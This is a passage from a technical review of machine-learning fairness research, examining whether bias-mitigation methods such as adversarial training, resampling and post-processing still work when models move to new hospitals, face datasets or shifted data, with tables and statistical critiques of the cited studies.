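Reddy, Sharma and colleagues examined the opposite direction in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021). They trained about 3,000 models in various setups, many of them skewed, and tested them on balanced data. Their main dataset, CI-MNIST, contains images of handwritten digits. A model must tell even digits, which stand for eligible people, from odd ones. The background colour is the sensitive attribute, with blue for the disadvantaged group and red for the other. Each image also has a small box at the top left or top right. The researchers could choose how often each colour and each box position appeared with even and odd digits.

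The study tested two ordinary neural networks and seven interventions that change how a network learns its representation. Four of the interventions use the adversarial training described earlier, two align the groups' representations among examples with the same outcome, and one confines the sensitive information to a separate part of the representation.

| Change in the training data | Sensitive attribute | Result on balanced test data |
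|---|---|---|
| Blue backgrounds fall from 50% of images to as little as 0.1% | Background | All models less fair, and less accurate for the blue group |
| Blue backgrounds appear on up to 99% of odd digits and as few as 1% of even digits | Background | A larger fall in fairness and accuracy |
| The box is on the left for 90% of even digits and 10% of odd digits | Background | Lower accuracy, no clear trend in fairness |
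| The same change in the box | Box position | Most models less fair, but less so than when background colour was the clue |

The last two rows describe the same change in the training data. The models relied on the box to predict whether a digit was even, and when the box stopped being a reliable indicator, they became less accurate for blue and red images alike. The problem therefore appeared in the fairness gap between left-box and right-box images, but not in the gap between blue and red images. An audit that covers only the listed sensitive attributes can miss a group that the shift harms.

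When blue backgrounds were rare in the training data or appeared mostly with odd digits, training produced less fair models, so their lower fairness was not strictly a failure of transfer. A blue even digit looks the same in training and testing, so a trained model would have roughly the same equalized odds gap on held-out data with the same skewed mix as the training data. A user could in principle detect this gap in the source data, but not with only a handful of images from the rare group.

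In the most extreme case, the training data had 25 blue images and 24,975 red ones. To find out whether the problem was the small number of blue images or their small share, the researchers kept the ratio and made the dataset up to 1,000 times larger. One of the strongest interventions improved as the number of blue images grew, though it never did as well as with balanced data. The ordinary network gained little from the extra images. A user of that intervention could therefore recover part of the lost fairness by collecting more data in the same proportions.

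Results on the Adult dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute, followed the same trends. But the researchers could vary the mix of the two groups only by moving the age cutoff between them, so the groups included different people from one test to the next.

Reddy and colleagues averaged results over three random seeds and, for each metric separately, reported the best test result among all the settings they had tried. A model's reported accuracy and fairness may therefore come from different settings, so a user could not count on getting both. The failures are more convincing because they appeared even under this favourable reporting. Skewed training data weakened the interventions, but they were still fairer overall than the ordinary networks.

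### Known errors in the training data

In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) built shifts using software that adds a chosen bias to the training data and leaves the test data clean. They first tested how well the result Blum and Stangl proved, mentioned earlier, holds on limited data.

The researchers simulated people with three features, 20% of whom belonged to a minority group, and gave each group an ideal decision rule. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random and deleted some of the minority's positive examples from the training data. They trained logistic regression models on this data with and without an equalized odds constraint, which they imposed using a version of the reductions method. They repeated each simulation 50 times and measured how often each model's decisions matched the ideal rule's on clean test data.

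| Training examples | Average match with the ideal rule, constrained model | Comparison with the untreated model |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% | Often worse when few or a moderate number of positives were missing |
| 3,000 | 94.2% | Worse when 20% or fewer of the minority's positives were missing |
| 30,000 | 98.2% | Better at almost every level of bias |

The proof assumes unlimited data, and here even a model with seven parameters needed about 30,000 examples to approach the ideal rule. With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's positives missing, the constrained model matched the ideal rule for only about 64% of the minority. Fewer wrong labels would probably reduce the number of examples needed, but the constraint may still work poorly on small datasets. If the bias is mild, the constraint may do more harm than good.

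The proof also assumes equal base rates. When the ideal rule selected 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority, and 40% of the minority's positives were missing, the constrained model agreed with the ideal rule for only 42% of the minority, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

A model that satisfies equalized odds cannot match the ideal rule, because the ideal rule's true positive rate differs between the groups. Out of 100 people in the minority, the ideal rule selects 50. After the random flips, 30 of those 50 have a positive label, and so do 20 of the people it rejects, so its true positive rate is 30/50, or 60%. Out of 100 people in the majority, it selects 80. Of these, 48 have a positive label, and so do 8 of the 20 it rejects, so its true positive rate is 48/56, or 86%. Deleting some of the minority's positives at random does not change the 60%, because it removes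 the same fraction of the positives the rule selects and the positives it rejects.

With equal base rates and 30,000 training examples, the researchers then tried other biases:

- Deleting minority records regardless of outcome did little harm at first, but the match for the minority fell to 69% when 99% of the records were gone.
- Flipping labels at a different rate in the minority than in the majority lowered the match for the minority, and more so as the rates diverged. This is a conditional shift.
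- Replacing one feature with zero for some of the minority usually left the match above 95%. When the feature was missing for the whole minority, the match was 63.5%.

Group thresholds performed about as well as constrained training when the proof's conditions held. When a feature was missing, constrained training matched the ideal rule more often because it could trade a little fairness for accuracy.

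All these figures measure how close a model came to the ideal rule, not the effect on a fairness gap. Akpinar and colleagues warn that their simulated biases are much simpler than real ones, and treat the results as hypotheses for further research.

Because they had the clean data, the researchers could show how a biased test set can mislead. In another experiment, they deleted examples from one group and then applied an intervention that removes correlations between the sensitive attribute and the other features. Measured on the biased data, the intervention seemed to improve accuracy more as the bias grew, but on the clean data it made little difference. By contrast, in the COMPAS experiment by Maity and colleagues, a small gain appeared on the target data but not on the source data.

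## Do interventions hold from one hospital to another?

Results from medicine are less encouraging than those from census data. Interventions that made a model fair for one set of patients often worked less well for another, and in one test post-processing roughly tripled the gap it was meant to close. For some diseases, however, a model's fairness in one hospital predicts its fairness elsewhere very well. Patients, equipment and record-keeping usually all differ between hospitals, which makes it harder to tell why an intervention failed.

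### From general to cardiac intensive care

The clearest failure happened inside a single hospital. Schrouff and colleagues used intensive care records from a Boston hospital, covering 2001 to 2012. The source was 17,641 patients in the medical, surgical and trauma units, and the target was 10,442 patients in two units for heart patients. A neural network used the first 24 hours of each patient's record to predict whether the patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days. Its inputs did not include the reason for admission.

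Without an intervention, the model's accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 percentage points in both kinds of unit. But patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac units.

The researchers then post-processed the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. In the general units, the equalized odds gap fell to about 0.00001 and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the equalized odds gap was 0.16 (±0.04) with post-processing and 0.05 (±0.008) without it, a difference too large for the margins of error to explain. The accuracy gap there rose to 11.4 points. Post-processing for demographic parity did less harm. It also brought the gap almost to zero in the general units, but in the cardiac units the gap was 7.8 points, slightly larger than without post-processing.

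The reversal may be one reason for the harm. If post-processing learned to favour middle-aged patients in the general units, it would have helped a group that already had an advantage in the cardiac units. Schrouff and colleagues did not test this explanation. They had expected the failure because of the kind of shift they found in the data.

### Finding out what shifted

To identify a shift, Schrouff and colleagues draw a causal graph and test each variable in it. For a skin disease whose causes include age and sex, the test works as follows:

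1. Train a classifier to tell source patients from target patients using only age and sex.
2. Use its output to weight the patients so that age and sex have the same distribution in both places.
3. Compare the weighted frequency of the disease in the two places, and repeat the comparison on many random resamples of the data.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of young patients and 30% of old patients in both the source and target populations, but 75% of source patients are young and only 25% of target patients are. The disease then affects 15% of the source population and 25% of the target population. If both populations are weighted to be half young, the rate is 20% in each, so the change in age explains the whole difference. If the disease instead affected 40% of old patients in the target population, the weighted rates would be 20% and 25%, and the remaining difference would be evidence of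 a separate shift in the disease.

Images have too many dimensions to compare directly, so the researchers compared the outputs of a model trained to recognise the diseases. To check the method, they compared random halves of the same data, and it gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. They also removed some young patients with one condition from the source data, and the test correctly identified the change.

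They applied the test to the intensive care data and to the skin model described earlier, whose accuracy gap between age groups grew from about 1 point in the United States to 13 in Colombia. The model was trained on 12,024 American cases to classify disease into 27 categories, and the researchers counted a prediction as right if the correct category was among the model's top three. The Colombian data contained 1,843 cases.

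| Variable, after balancing its causes | Skin: United States to Colombia | Intensive care: general to cardiac |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older | Older |
| Sex | Similar | 65% male, up from 50% |
| Diseases | 3 of 27 categories differed | 5 of 30 existing illnesses differed |
| Treatments | Not in the graph | Differed |
| Images, or laboratory results and vital signs | Differed | No significant difference |
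| Length of stay | Not in the graph | No significant difference |

The intensive care shift was therefore compound, like the skin shift. The unrecorded reason for admission probably affected everything else. Singh and colleagues propose using only inputs that satisfy a fairness condition, which would leave this model with no inputs.

The two non-significant results are weaker evidence than the others because the test compares averages, so it can miss a change in spread, and it has little power in small samples. Schrouff and colleagues advise using it to find problems, not to certify that a variable is stable. The full test also needs diagnoses from the target hospital, so that hospital has to label some of its own cases first.

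### Ten interventions on medical images

Post-processing in one hospital is a single case. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets of X-rays, skin photographs, eye images, and heart, lung and brain scans. The sensitive attributes were age, sex, race and skin type. They compared an ordinary untreated model with ten other methods:

- resampling, which shows the model each group equally often
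- a separate output layer for each group
- three kinds of adversarial training
- two methods that separate sensitive information from the rest of the representation
- the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues
- two general methods, SWAD and SAM, which ignore groups and look for networks whose accuracy barely changes when their parameters do.

They did not test post-processing.

Zong and colleagues also compared three rules for choosing a model's settings. The first picks the model with the highest overall AUROC. The second picks the model whose group AUROCs come closest to the best that any model achieved for each group. The third considers only models where no other model does better for one group without doing worse for another, and picks the one with the highest worst-group AUROC, meaning the AUROC for the group it serves worst. Among models trained without a fairness intervention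 and tested in-distribution, the third rule significantly improved worst-group AUROC compared with the first, without significantly lowering overall AUROC. The researchers then applied the third rule to every method, so the baseline had already been selected for fairness, which left less for the interventions to improve.

The researchers ranked all eleven methods for each combination of dataset and attribute, then averaged the ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than expected by chance, and a Nemenyi test then checks which pairs of methods differ. The out-of-distribution tests used only two pairs of datasets. The researchers trained models on chest X-rays from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and tested them on X-rays from Stanford (CheXpert), and vice versa. They also trained models on brain scans made with weaker magnets and tested them on scans made with stronger ones.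 The table shows average ranks for some of the methods, where 1 is best and 11 is worst.

| Method | AUROC gap, in-distribution | AUROC gap, out-of-distribution | Worst-group AUROC, in-distribution | Worst-group AUROC, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Resampling | 7.5 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Worst-group training | 5.2 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| Adversarial training (LAFTR) | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 6.4 |
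| Adversarial training (LNL) | 5.6 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| SWAD | 6.4 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

No method was significantly better than the untreated model on any measure, either in-distribution or out-of-distribution. But the out-of-distribution result is weaker than it sounds. In a Nemenyi test of k methods on N combinations, two average ranks must differ by more than

q × √( k(k+1) / 6N ),

where q is about 3.22 for eleven methods. With eight combinations, the required difference is 5.3. The untreated model's average rank for the AUROC gap was 5.9, so even a method that came first every time would have been only 4.9 ranks ahead. The test could not have detected an improvement over the untreated model, however large. The in-distribution tests covered 18 combinations, which lowers the required difference to 3.6. An average rank of 2 would have been enough there, and no method came close for the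 gap.

Judging by the ranks, success on the source data is a poor predictor of success elsewhere. Worst-group training had the best average rank for the gap between groups in-distribution and the second worst out-of-distribution. Some of this change may come from the choice of datasets, because the out-of-distribution tests covered fewer of them, and the scans from stronger magnets came from only 80 patients. SWAD was the most consistent method for accuracy, ranking first for the worst-served group in both settings without using group information, but it did not stand out at reducing the gap.

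### When does fairness on the source predict fairness elsewhere?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied this question with 3,456 models trained on the Boston X-rays. The four tasks were detecting fluid around the lungs, detecting a collapsed lung, detecting an enlarged heart, and recognising an X-ray with no abnormality. The sensitive attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. For each task and attribute, the researchers trained models with no intervention and with each of five methods, including resampling, worst-group training and two kinds of adversarial training. They trained each kind of model with 12 settings and three random starts per setting.

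They measured the error most likely to delay treatment. For the three diseases, this is the share of ill patients whom the model misses. For recognising a normal X-ray, it is the share of ill patients whom the model calls healthy. The gap is the difference in this share between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

In-distribution, models trained without a fairness intervention to detect enlarged hearts had a gap of about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Worst-group training and adversarial training could each close this gap with a similar AUROC. Interventions could also reduce gaps in skin and eye images, but the researchers tested those models only in-distribution.

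They tested the X-ray models on five external datasets: one from Stanford, two from Bethesda in Maryland, one from Alicante and one from Hanoi. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, they calculated the correlation between the models' gaps in Boston and their gaps on the external data.

| Correlation between gaps in Boston and elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative (for example −0.50 for collapsed lung, by sex and race) | 5 |
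| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or above (for example 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, by age) | 8 |

With a correlation of 0.98, a hospital that chose the fairest model in Boston would also get one of the fairest elsewhere, but at −0.50 it would tend to get one of the less fair models. In contrast, models with higher AUROC in Boston also had higher AUROC elsewhere in every combination.

A correlation can be high even when gaps grow. If every model's gap doubled in the new hospitals, the correlation would be exactly 1. Correlations also tend to be higher when the models' gaps differ more to begin with. Age gaps differed widely between models because they were often large and some interventions almost removed them.

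The estimate of −0.50 is based on less data. It compares White men with Black women, and Stanford is the only external dataset that records race. The Boston test set has 5,027 images of Black women. If collapsed lungs were as common among them as in the whole dataset (3.4%), only about 170 of those images would show one, and the share a model missed could have a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. But this kind of noise usually moves a correlation towards zero, so it does not easily explain a significantly negative one.

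Yang and colleagues also split each changed gap into the contributions of the two groups. If Δ is the change in a group's error rate between source and target, then

gap on target = gap on source + Δ₁ − Δ₂.

In one example, a model trained at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays, without a fairness intervention, was tested in Boston. The share of ill patients it wrongly classified as healthy differed between women and men by 0.1 percentage points at Stanford and 3.2 in Boston. That share rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 among men, so almost all of the Boston gap came from the larger increase among women.

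The equation is always true, so it can't explain why the women's error rate rose, but it is useful because two hospitals with the same gap may need different remedies. At one, the model may have gotten worse for one group, while at the other it may have improved for one group and stayed the same for the second. Across the tasks and attributes examined, the unequal effect of the shift made up a substantial part of the gap on the target. A developer who closes only the gap on the source therefore leaves much of the target gap in place.

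### Should a hospital choose the model that knows least about its patients?

Yang and colleagues found that a model's internal representation often contains enough information to predict a patient's age, sex or race. In the Boston data, models that encoded more of this information had larger fairness gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the five examples they report. They therefore suggest choosing the model that encodes the least demographic information rather than the one with the smallest fairness gap on the source data.

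They tested this advice on 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. They first discarded models whose AUROC was more than 5% below that of the best untreated model. They then used eight rules to choose models from the Boston results alone, and compared each chosen model's external gap with the smallest external gap of any model they had kept. On average, the model that was worst at predicting the sensitive attribute had a smaller external gap than the model with the smallest gap in Boston. In a separate comparison of methods, one form of adversarial training produced smaller external gaps on average than no intervention.

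This is the best evidence in these studies that an intervention can help in a new hospital. One plausible reason for the result is that a model that cannot recognise a patient's group cannot use it as a shortcut that stops working elsewhere. Another is luck, since the model with the smallest measured gap out of hundreds probably did well partly because of the particular patients in the sample.

The statistical support for the comparison of rules is weaker than the P value suggests. The reported value is below 10⁻⁹³, but a rank-sum test on two sets of 42 results cannot give a value below about 10⁻²⁴. The researchers resampled their results 1,000 times and appear to have run the test on the resampled averages. More resampling would make the P value smaller without adding evidence. The 42 combinations also overlap heavily, since 16 of them use the Stanford data.

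Other results are mixed. In tests by Zong and colleagues, one form of adversarial training ranked first for the out-of-distribution gap and another ranked last. Jones and Glocker found that removing group information can make a model less accurate for everyone when the group is hard to tell from the image. A model may also encode a patient's age without using it, or use it for good medical reasons. The advice seems reasonable for choosing between models of similar accuracy, but a hospital would still need to measure the gap on its own patients.

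### When the patients' ages change

Adversarial training did worse in a direct test of a shift in patient age. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) resampled the same Boston and Stanford X-ray datasets so that the training and test patients in each had increasingly different ages. They did not move models between the two hospitals. They describe the training patients as younger and the test patients as older, although their printed sampling formula implies the opposite.

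They treated age as continuous. Among patients with the disease, they estimated how the odds of a positive prediction changed with each year of age, and they did the same for patients without it. They averaged the sizes of the two coefficients and converted the result to a change per decade. For adversarial training in Boston without a shift, the coefficients were 0.0131 and 0.0262, so the result is

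exp(10 × 0.01965) − 1 = 22%.

A model whose error rates did not depend on age would score zero. The table gives the scores on the test patients, as percentages.

| Method | Boston, no shift | Boston, moderate | Boston, strong | Stanford, no shift | Stanford, moderate | Stanford, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 32.2 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| Adversarial training | 21.7 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 13.0 | 17.6 |
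| Resampling | 30.9 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 12.3 | 12.7 | 15.6 |
| Worst-group training | 21.3 | 28.6 | 35.9 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 16.4 |
| New method | 17.7 | 21.3 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 |

The score of the model with no intervention hardly changed, so the interventions helped less because they became less effective, not because the task became less fair. In Boston, adversarial training improved the score by 10.5 points without a shift but by only 0.1 under the strongest one. Resampling and worst-group training ended up worse than no intervention. At Stanford, all three still helped a little.

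The new method designed by Kurian and colleagues held up best under the shift. After one pass through the training data, it measures the model's error on each image and fits a line relating that error to age, separately for patients with and without the disease. It then penalises the slope of these lines for the rest of training. The model can still use age, as long as its errors do not rise or fall steadily with age. But Kurian and colleagues chose a test that suits their method, as with other shifts that researchers build.

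The researchers also trained new models on different data for each level of shift, instead of testing one model on increasingly different patients. They do not report how fair each model was on patients like those it was trained on. An intervention that scored badly under the strongest shift may therefore have failed to transfer, or it may have worked poorly even on those patients because the training data included so few people of some ages.

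### Adding generated images

All these interventions are limited to the patients in the source data. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) created more training examples with diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise step by step.

Researchers trained an image generator on 201,055 chest X-rays from Stanford, then trained a diagnostic model entirely on generated images. They tested the model on 17,723 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, none of whose data was used in training. Compared with a model trained on real images, its average AUROC over five conditions was 5.2% higher and its AUROC gap between men and women was 44.6% smaller, both in relative terms. The researchers gave the generator only the diagnoses, not the patients' sex, so the smaller gap seems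 to be a side effect of better diagnosis in general. They could not check race because the Bethesda data did not include it.

The skin experiment was closer to a fairness intervention. The researchers cut the American training data to at most 100 examples from the less common sex, then generated equal numbers of images of men and women. On Australian patients, the model detected 63.5% more of the high-risk cases, mostly skin cancers, than the baseline, and the gap between the sexes was less than a seventh as large. Repeating images from the smaller group narrowed the gap only slightly.

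But this was an easier test of transfer because the generator, unlike the baseline, had learned from unlabelled images from the Australian clinics as well as the American ones. A hospital that can collect unlabelled images before using a model could do the same. Ktena and colleagues also point out that a poor generator could make bias worse, for example by producing incorrect images of a rare group. In their check, dermatologists judged only half of the generated skin images good enough for diagnosis.

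### Labels, prevalence, equipment or thresholds?

A gap can appear in a new hospital even when the model treats patients exactly as before, because the hospital labels them differently. Suppose a model detects 80% of true cases in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. In the new hospital, a fifth of the positive labels in one group are mistakes. The measured detection rate for that group is then

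0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%,

and a gap of 14 points appears on paper. Ktena and colleagues note that the Stanford and Bethesda datasets had separate labelling procedures. Zong and colleagues cite a study in which a radiologist relabelled some of the Stanford X-rays and found many more errors in some groups than in others. Labelling could therefore explain some of the results on chest X-rays, but none of these researchers relabelled the source and target to a common standard to find out how much.

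Prevalence differs widely between datasets. Collapsed lungs appear in 3.4% of the images from Boston, 28.4% of those in one Bethesda dataset and 0.3% of those from Alicante. But as in the earlier examples of label shift, a change in prevalence alone does not affect error rates at a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues also rebalanced a test set so that each disease was equally common in every group. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

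Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, took a model trained at Stanford and tested it on 397,150 American veterans. The model predicts whether a patient will get a new opioid prescription three to six months after surgery, which happened to 14.7% of the Stanford patients and 34.3% of the veterans. AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70, and gaps appeared between groups. Among the veterans, AUROC was 0.68 for those who had not taken opioids in the year before surgery and 0.63 for those who had. It was 0.68 for Hispanic veterans and 0.70 for others.

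A change in prevalence alone does not change AUROC or error rates, so the patients must have differed in other ways too. The smallest gaps may have existed at Stanford as well, because a difference of 0.02 could easily have gone undetected in its test set of 8,301 patients. Retraining on the veterans' data raised AUROC to 0.82, but a gap remained between veterans with and without earlier opioid use. The researchers did not try a fairness intervention.

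Prevalence did change how useful the model was. Net benefit weighs the patients whom a clinic is right to treat against those it treats needlessly:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1−t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients and t is the lowest risk at which the clinic would treat someone. If a share p of patients have the outcome, treating everyone gives p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is zero when t equals p. For patients with earlier opioid use, Naderalvojoud and colleagues found that this point moved from about 0.2 at Stanford to about 0.5 among the veterans. In other words, the outcome went from affecting about a fifth of this group to about half. A clinic willing to treat at a risk of 30% would gain nothing by treating all such patients at Stanford, but would gain by treating all such veterans even without a model.

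Equipment affects accuracy. Ktena and colleagues also worked with images of lymph tissue, which hospitals stain in different ways. A model trained with both generated images and random colour changes was 48.5% more accurate at an unseen hospital than a model trained with neither, but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained with colour changes alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model less sensitive to colour. The effect on fairness is unknown because the researchers did not compare groups of patients at the new hospital.

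A model can be fair at one threshold and unfair at another. Suppose the scores of ill patients are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one group and from 0.25 to 0.75 in the other. A threshold of 0.5 misses half of each group, but a threshold of 0.3 misses 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset by maximising the F1 score, which depends on prevalence, so some of the changes in the gaps they measured may come from moving the threshold. Threshold choice cannot explain the gaps that opened in the opioid study, because that study measured them with AUROC, which does not use a threshold.

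The intensive care case rules out more of these explanations than any other case. The outcome was length of stay, so differences in diagnosis can explain little, and all the units belonged to one hospital. Schrouff and colleagues found no significant shift in laboratory results or vital signs after balancing patients' ages, illnesses and treatments. The most likely cause is that heart patients differ from other intensive care patients, so adjustments fitted to one population were wrong for the other.

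## Do interventions hold for face images and text?

Few studies of face images or text compare models with and without an intervention on the same new data. In the clearest test on faces, an intervention halved the gap between racial groups on one dataset but had almost no effect on another. On text, one training method greatly reduced the gap on new comments, but the researchers had also used those comments to tune the method.

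### From one face dataset to another

Researchers have usually tested transfer by training a model on one public collection of face photographs and testing it on another. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained networks on UTKFace to tell men from women, then tested them on FairFace. They compared an untreated network with two kinds of adversarial training, LAFTR and CFair. Their equalized odds gap is the average of the two differences in error rates between White and Black people, rather than the larger one.

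| Model | Accuracy, UTKFace | Accuracy, FairFace | Gap, UTKFace | Gap, FairFace | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 92.9% | 74.5% | 4.8 points | 9.9 points | – |
| LAFTR | 93.2% | 74.4% | 2.4 points | 9.8 points | 0.1 points |
| CFair | 92.5% | 73.5% | 4.8 points | 7.3 points | 2.6 points |

A developer with only UTKFace would have chosen LAFTR, which made no difference on FairFace. CFair had no effect on UTKFace and seemed to help on FairFace, but the margins of error on those two FairFace gaps are 1.3 and 2.0 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

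The photographs in the two datasets come from different sources. UTKFace combines two older face collections with images from the web, while FairFace draws on Flickr, Twitter, newspapers and the web. The source can greatly affect accuracy. In *FairFace* (2019), a race classifier trained on UTKFace was right for 54% of faces in Twitter photographs and 77% in media photographs. The mix of people differs little, with Black people shown in about 34% of the UTKFace test images and 41% of the FairFace ones, and a change in group proportions alone would not affect equalized odds.

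The racial labels also differ. UTKFace has five categories, including "Others", while FairFace has seven, including Latino and Middle Eastern. Two teams of annotators could therefore put the same person in different groups, and some of the gap on the new dataset may come from labelling, as with chest X-rays from different hospitals. *Improving Bias in Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) has the same problems in the opposite direction, because it trains a model on FairFace and tests it on UTKFace and a third dataset.

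An and colleagues attribute the loss of fairness to conditions unrelated to group or outcome, such as lighting. As in the earlier example of easy and hard cases, a change in the mix of these conditions can create a gap between groups. A model that was fair in every kind of light would stay fair whatever the mix, as long as both groups had the same mix.

A test of this idea used computer-generated images of red and yellow objects. The task was to recognise each object's shape, with colour as the sensitive attribute. LAFTR stayed accurate and fair when the mix of object sizes changed and when the association between shape and colour reversed. It failed when the target data contained sizes missing from the source data. A new face dataset probably contains many conditions that are missing from the source, and training on the source cannot equalise error rates in those conditions.

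### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Face4FairShifts* that pairs of datasets such as UTKFace and FairFace differ too little visually to be a good test. Their dataset has 100,000 face images in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The photographs show celebrities, and most of the art and sketches come from web searches. Paid annotators gave each image 42 labels (39 in the paper's tables) covering 15 attributes, including gender, race, age, glasses and hairstyle. At least three people labelled each image, and a majority vote decided the final labels.

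To measure the shift, the researchers extracted features from the images using two networks trained on ordinary pictures. They compared the domains by plotting these features on a flat map that places similar images close together, and by calculating the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. By this measure, the shift was significantly larger than in FairFace or between UTKFace and FairFace.

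The comparison with the UTKFace–FairFace pair may be unfair, because the printed formula sums the divergences over all pairs of domains, and four domains make six pairs while two datasets make one. The comparison with FairFace is more convincing, because earlier researchers treated its seven racial groups as domains, which makes 21 pairs. But like the earlier measure of distance between states, this one leaves out outcomes and differences within groups, so a large value does not show which fairness metric is at risk.

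The researchers ran separate experiments on fairness, on shift and on both together. For fairness alone, they pooled the four domains, split the images at random and trained five interventions, including fair representations and the reductions method, to predict whether a face was elderly. The demographic parity gap was 7 to 9 points between men and women, and 14 to 16 points between Black people and everyone else. These gaps were larger than on the older face datasets, but because the split was random, this experiment did not test the interventions under shift.

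To test the effect of shift alone, they trained models on three domains and tested them on the fourth, holding out each domain in turn. They measured accuracy and F1 but no fairness gap. For predicting gender from faces, accuracy was 79.0% with an ordinary model, 55.8% with worst-group training and 85.3% with the best method.

The combined experiment also held out one domain at a time, but used six methods intended to stay fair under shift, including FCR, which An and colleagues proposed. The table shows the average results of five methods for predicting whether a face is elderly, with gaps in percentage points. Here the equalized odds gap is the sum of the two differences in error rates, which is twice the average that An and colleagues use.

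| Method | Accuracy (gender) | Demographic parity gap (gender) | Equalized odds gap (gender) | Accuracy (race) | Demographic parity gap (race) | Equalized odds gap (race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCR | 78.9% | 14.2 | 14.3 | 72.3% | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| EIIL | 76.1% | 14.9 | 15.2 | 69.1% | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| FATDM | 81.4% | 13.3 | 15.2 | 73.3% | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| FLAIR | 82.3% | 13.0 | 14.8 | 74.2% | 16.1 | 15.1 |
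| FEDORA | 82.2% | 12.5 | 13.2 | 74.5% | 16.0 | 14.6 |

The gaps between men and women are larger in the combined experiment than in the experiment on fairness alone, but the methods differ, so the shift may not be the cause. The combined experiment also has no untreated model, so nobody can calculate any method's effect on the target.

The accuracy figures are also a problem. In the shift experiment, worst-group training classified age correctly for 88.2% of faces but had an F1 score of 3.75 out of 100, which suggests that it labelled almost no faces elderly. If so, about 88% of the faces were non-elderly. If both experiments defined "elderly" the same way, a model that always answered "not elderly" would have been more accurate than every method in the table and would have had no gap.

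Race and age labels also mean something different in drawings. They record what annotators think the artist depicted, so a gap between groups of cartoon faces does not measure a difference in how a model treats people. Lin and colleagues built a demanding test of visual change, but moving a face classifier from one set of cameras to another is a milder shift.

### How much is there to transfer?

An intervention that has little effect on its source population has little effect that could carry over to another. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, measured the effect on the source population in seven image datasets: four of people, two of skin disease and one of birds. They split most of the datasets at random, so the study mainly tests fairness without shift.

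They tuned 13 methods and an untreated baseline separately on each dataset, which took more than 10,000 hours on A100 chips. For the baseline, they found the best accuracy that any untreated model achieved for each group, then chose the model that came closest to both accuracies. For the other methods, they preferred models that were more accurate than this baseline for both groups. The table shows how often the chosen models beat the baseline for both groups on the test images. It includes results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to detect wavy hair and the groups were men and women.

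| Method | Datasets where both groups did better than with the baseline | Accuracy, CelebA | Equalized odds gap, CelebA | Demographic parity gap, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | – | 86.6% | 18.1 points | 32.8 points |
| Random image changes (RandAugment) | 7 of 7 | 86.7% | 18.3 points | 32.6 points |
| Adversarial training (LAFTR) | 3 of 7 | 86.6% | 18.9 points | 33.1 points |
| Resampling | 2 of 7 | 86.4% | 18.2 points | 32.6 points |
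| Fairness penalty (MCDP) | 2 of 7 | 80.3% | 10.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Worst-group training | 1 of 7 | 86.1% | 21.3 points | 33.6 points |
| Fairness penalty (GapReg) | 0 of 7 | 85.6% | 6.1 points | 24.1 points |

Most of the fairness methods did not significantly outperform the tuned baseline once accuracy was taken into account. The two fairness penalties did reduce the gaps on CelebA, but they also lowered accuracy somewhat. RandAugment, which randomly alters training images and was not designed to improve fairness, was the most reliable way to help both groups. However, it left a slightly larger difference in accuracy between the groups on five of the seven datasets, so its main benefit was better prediction overall.

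A method called DFR beat the baseline for both groups on all seven datasets when measured on the validation images that Tan and colleagues used to choose models. On the test images, it beat the baseline for both groups on only two datasets, even though in most cases the validation and test sets were random samples of the same data.

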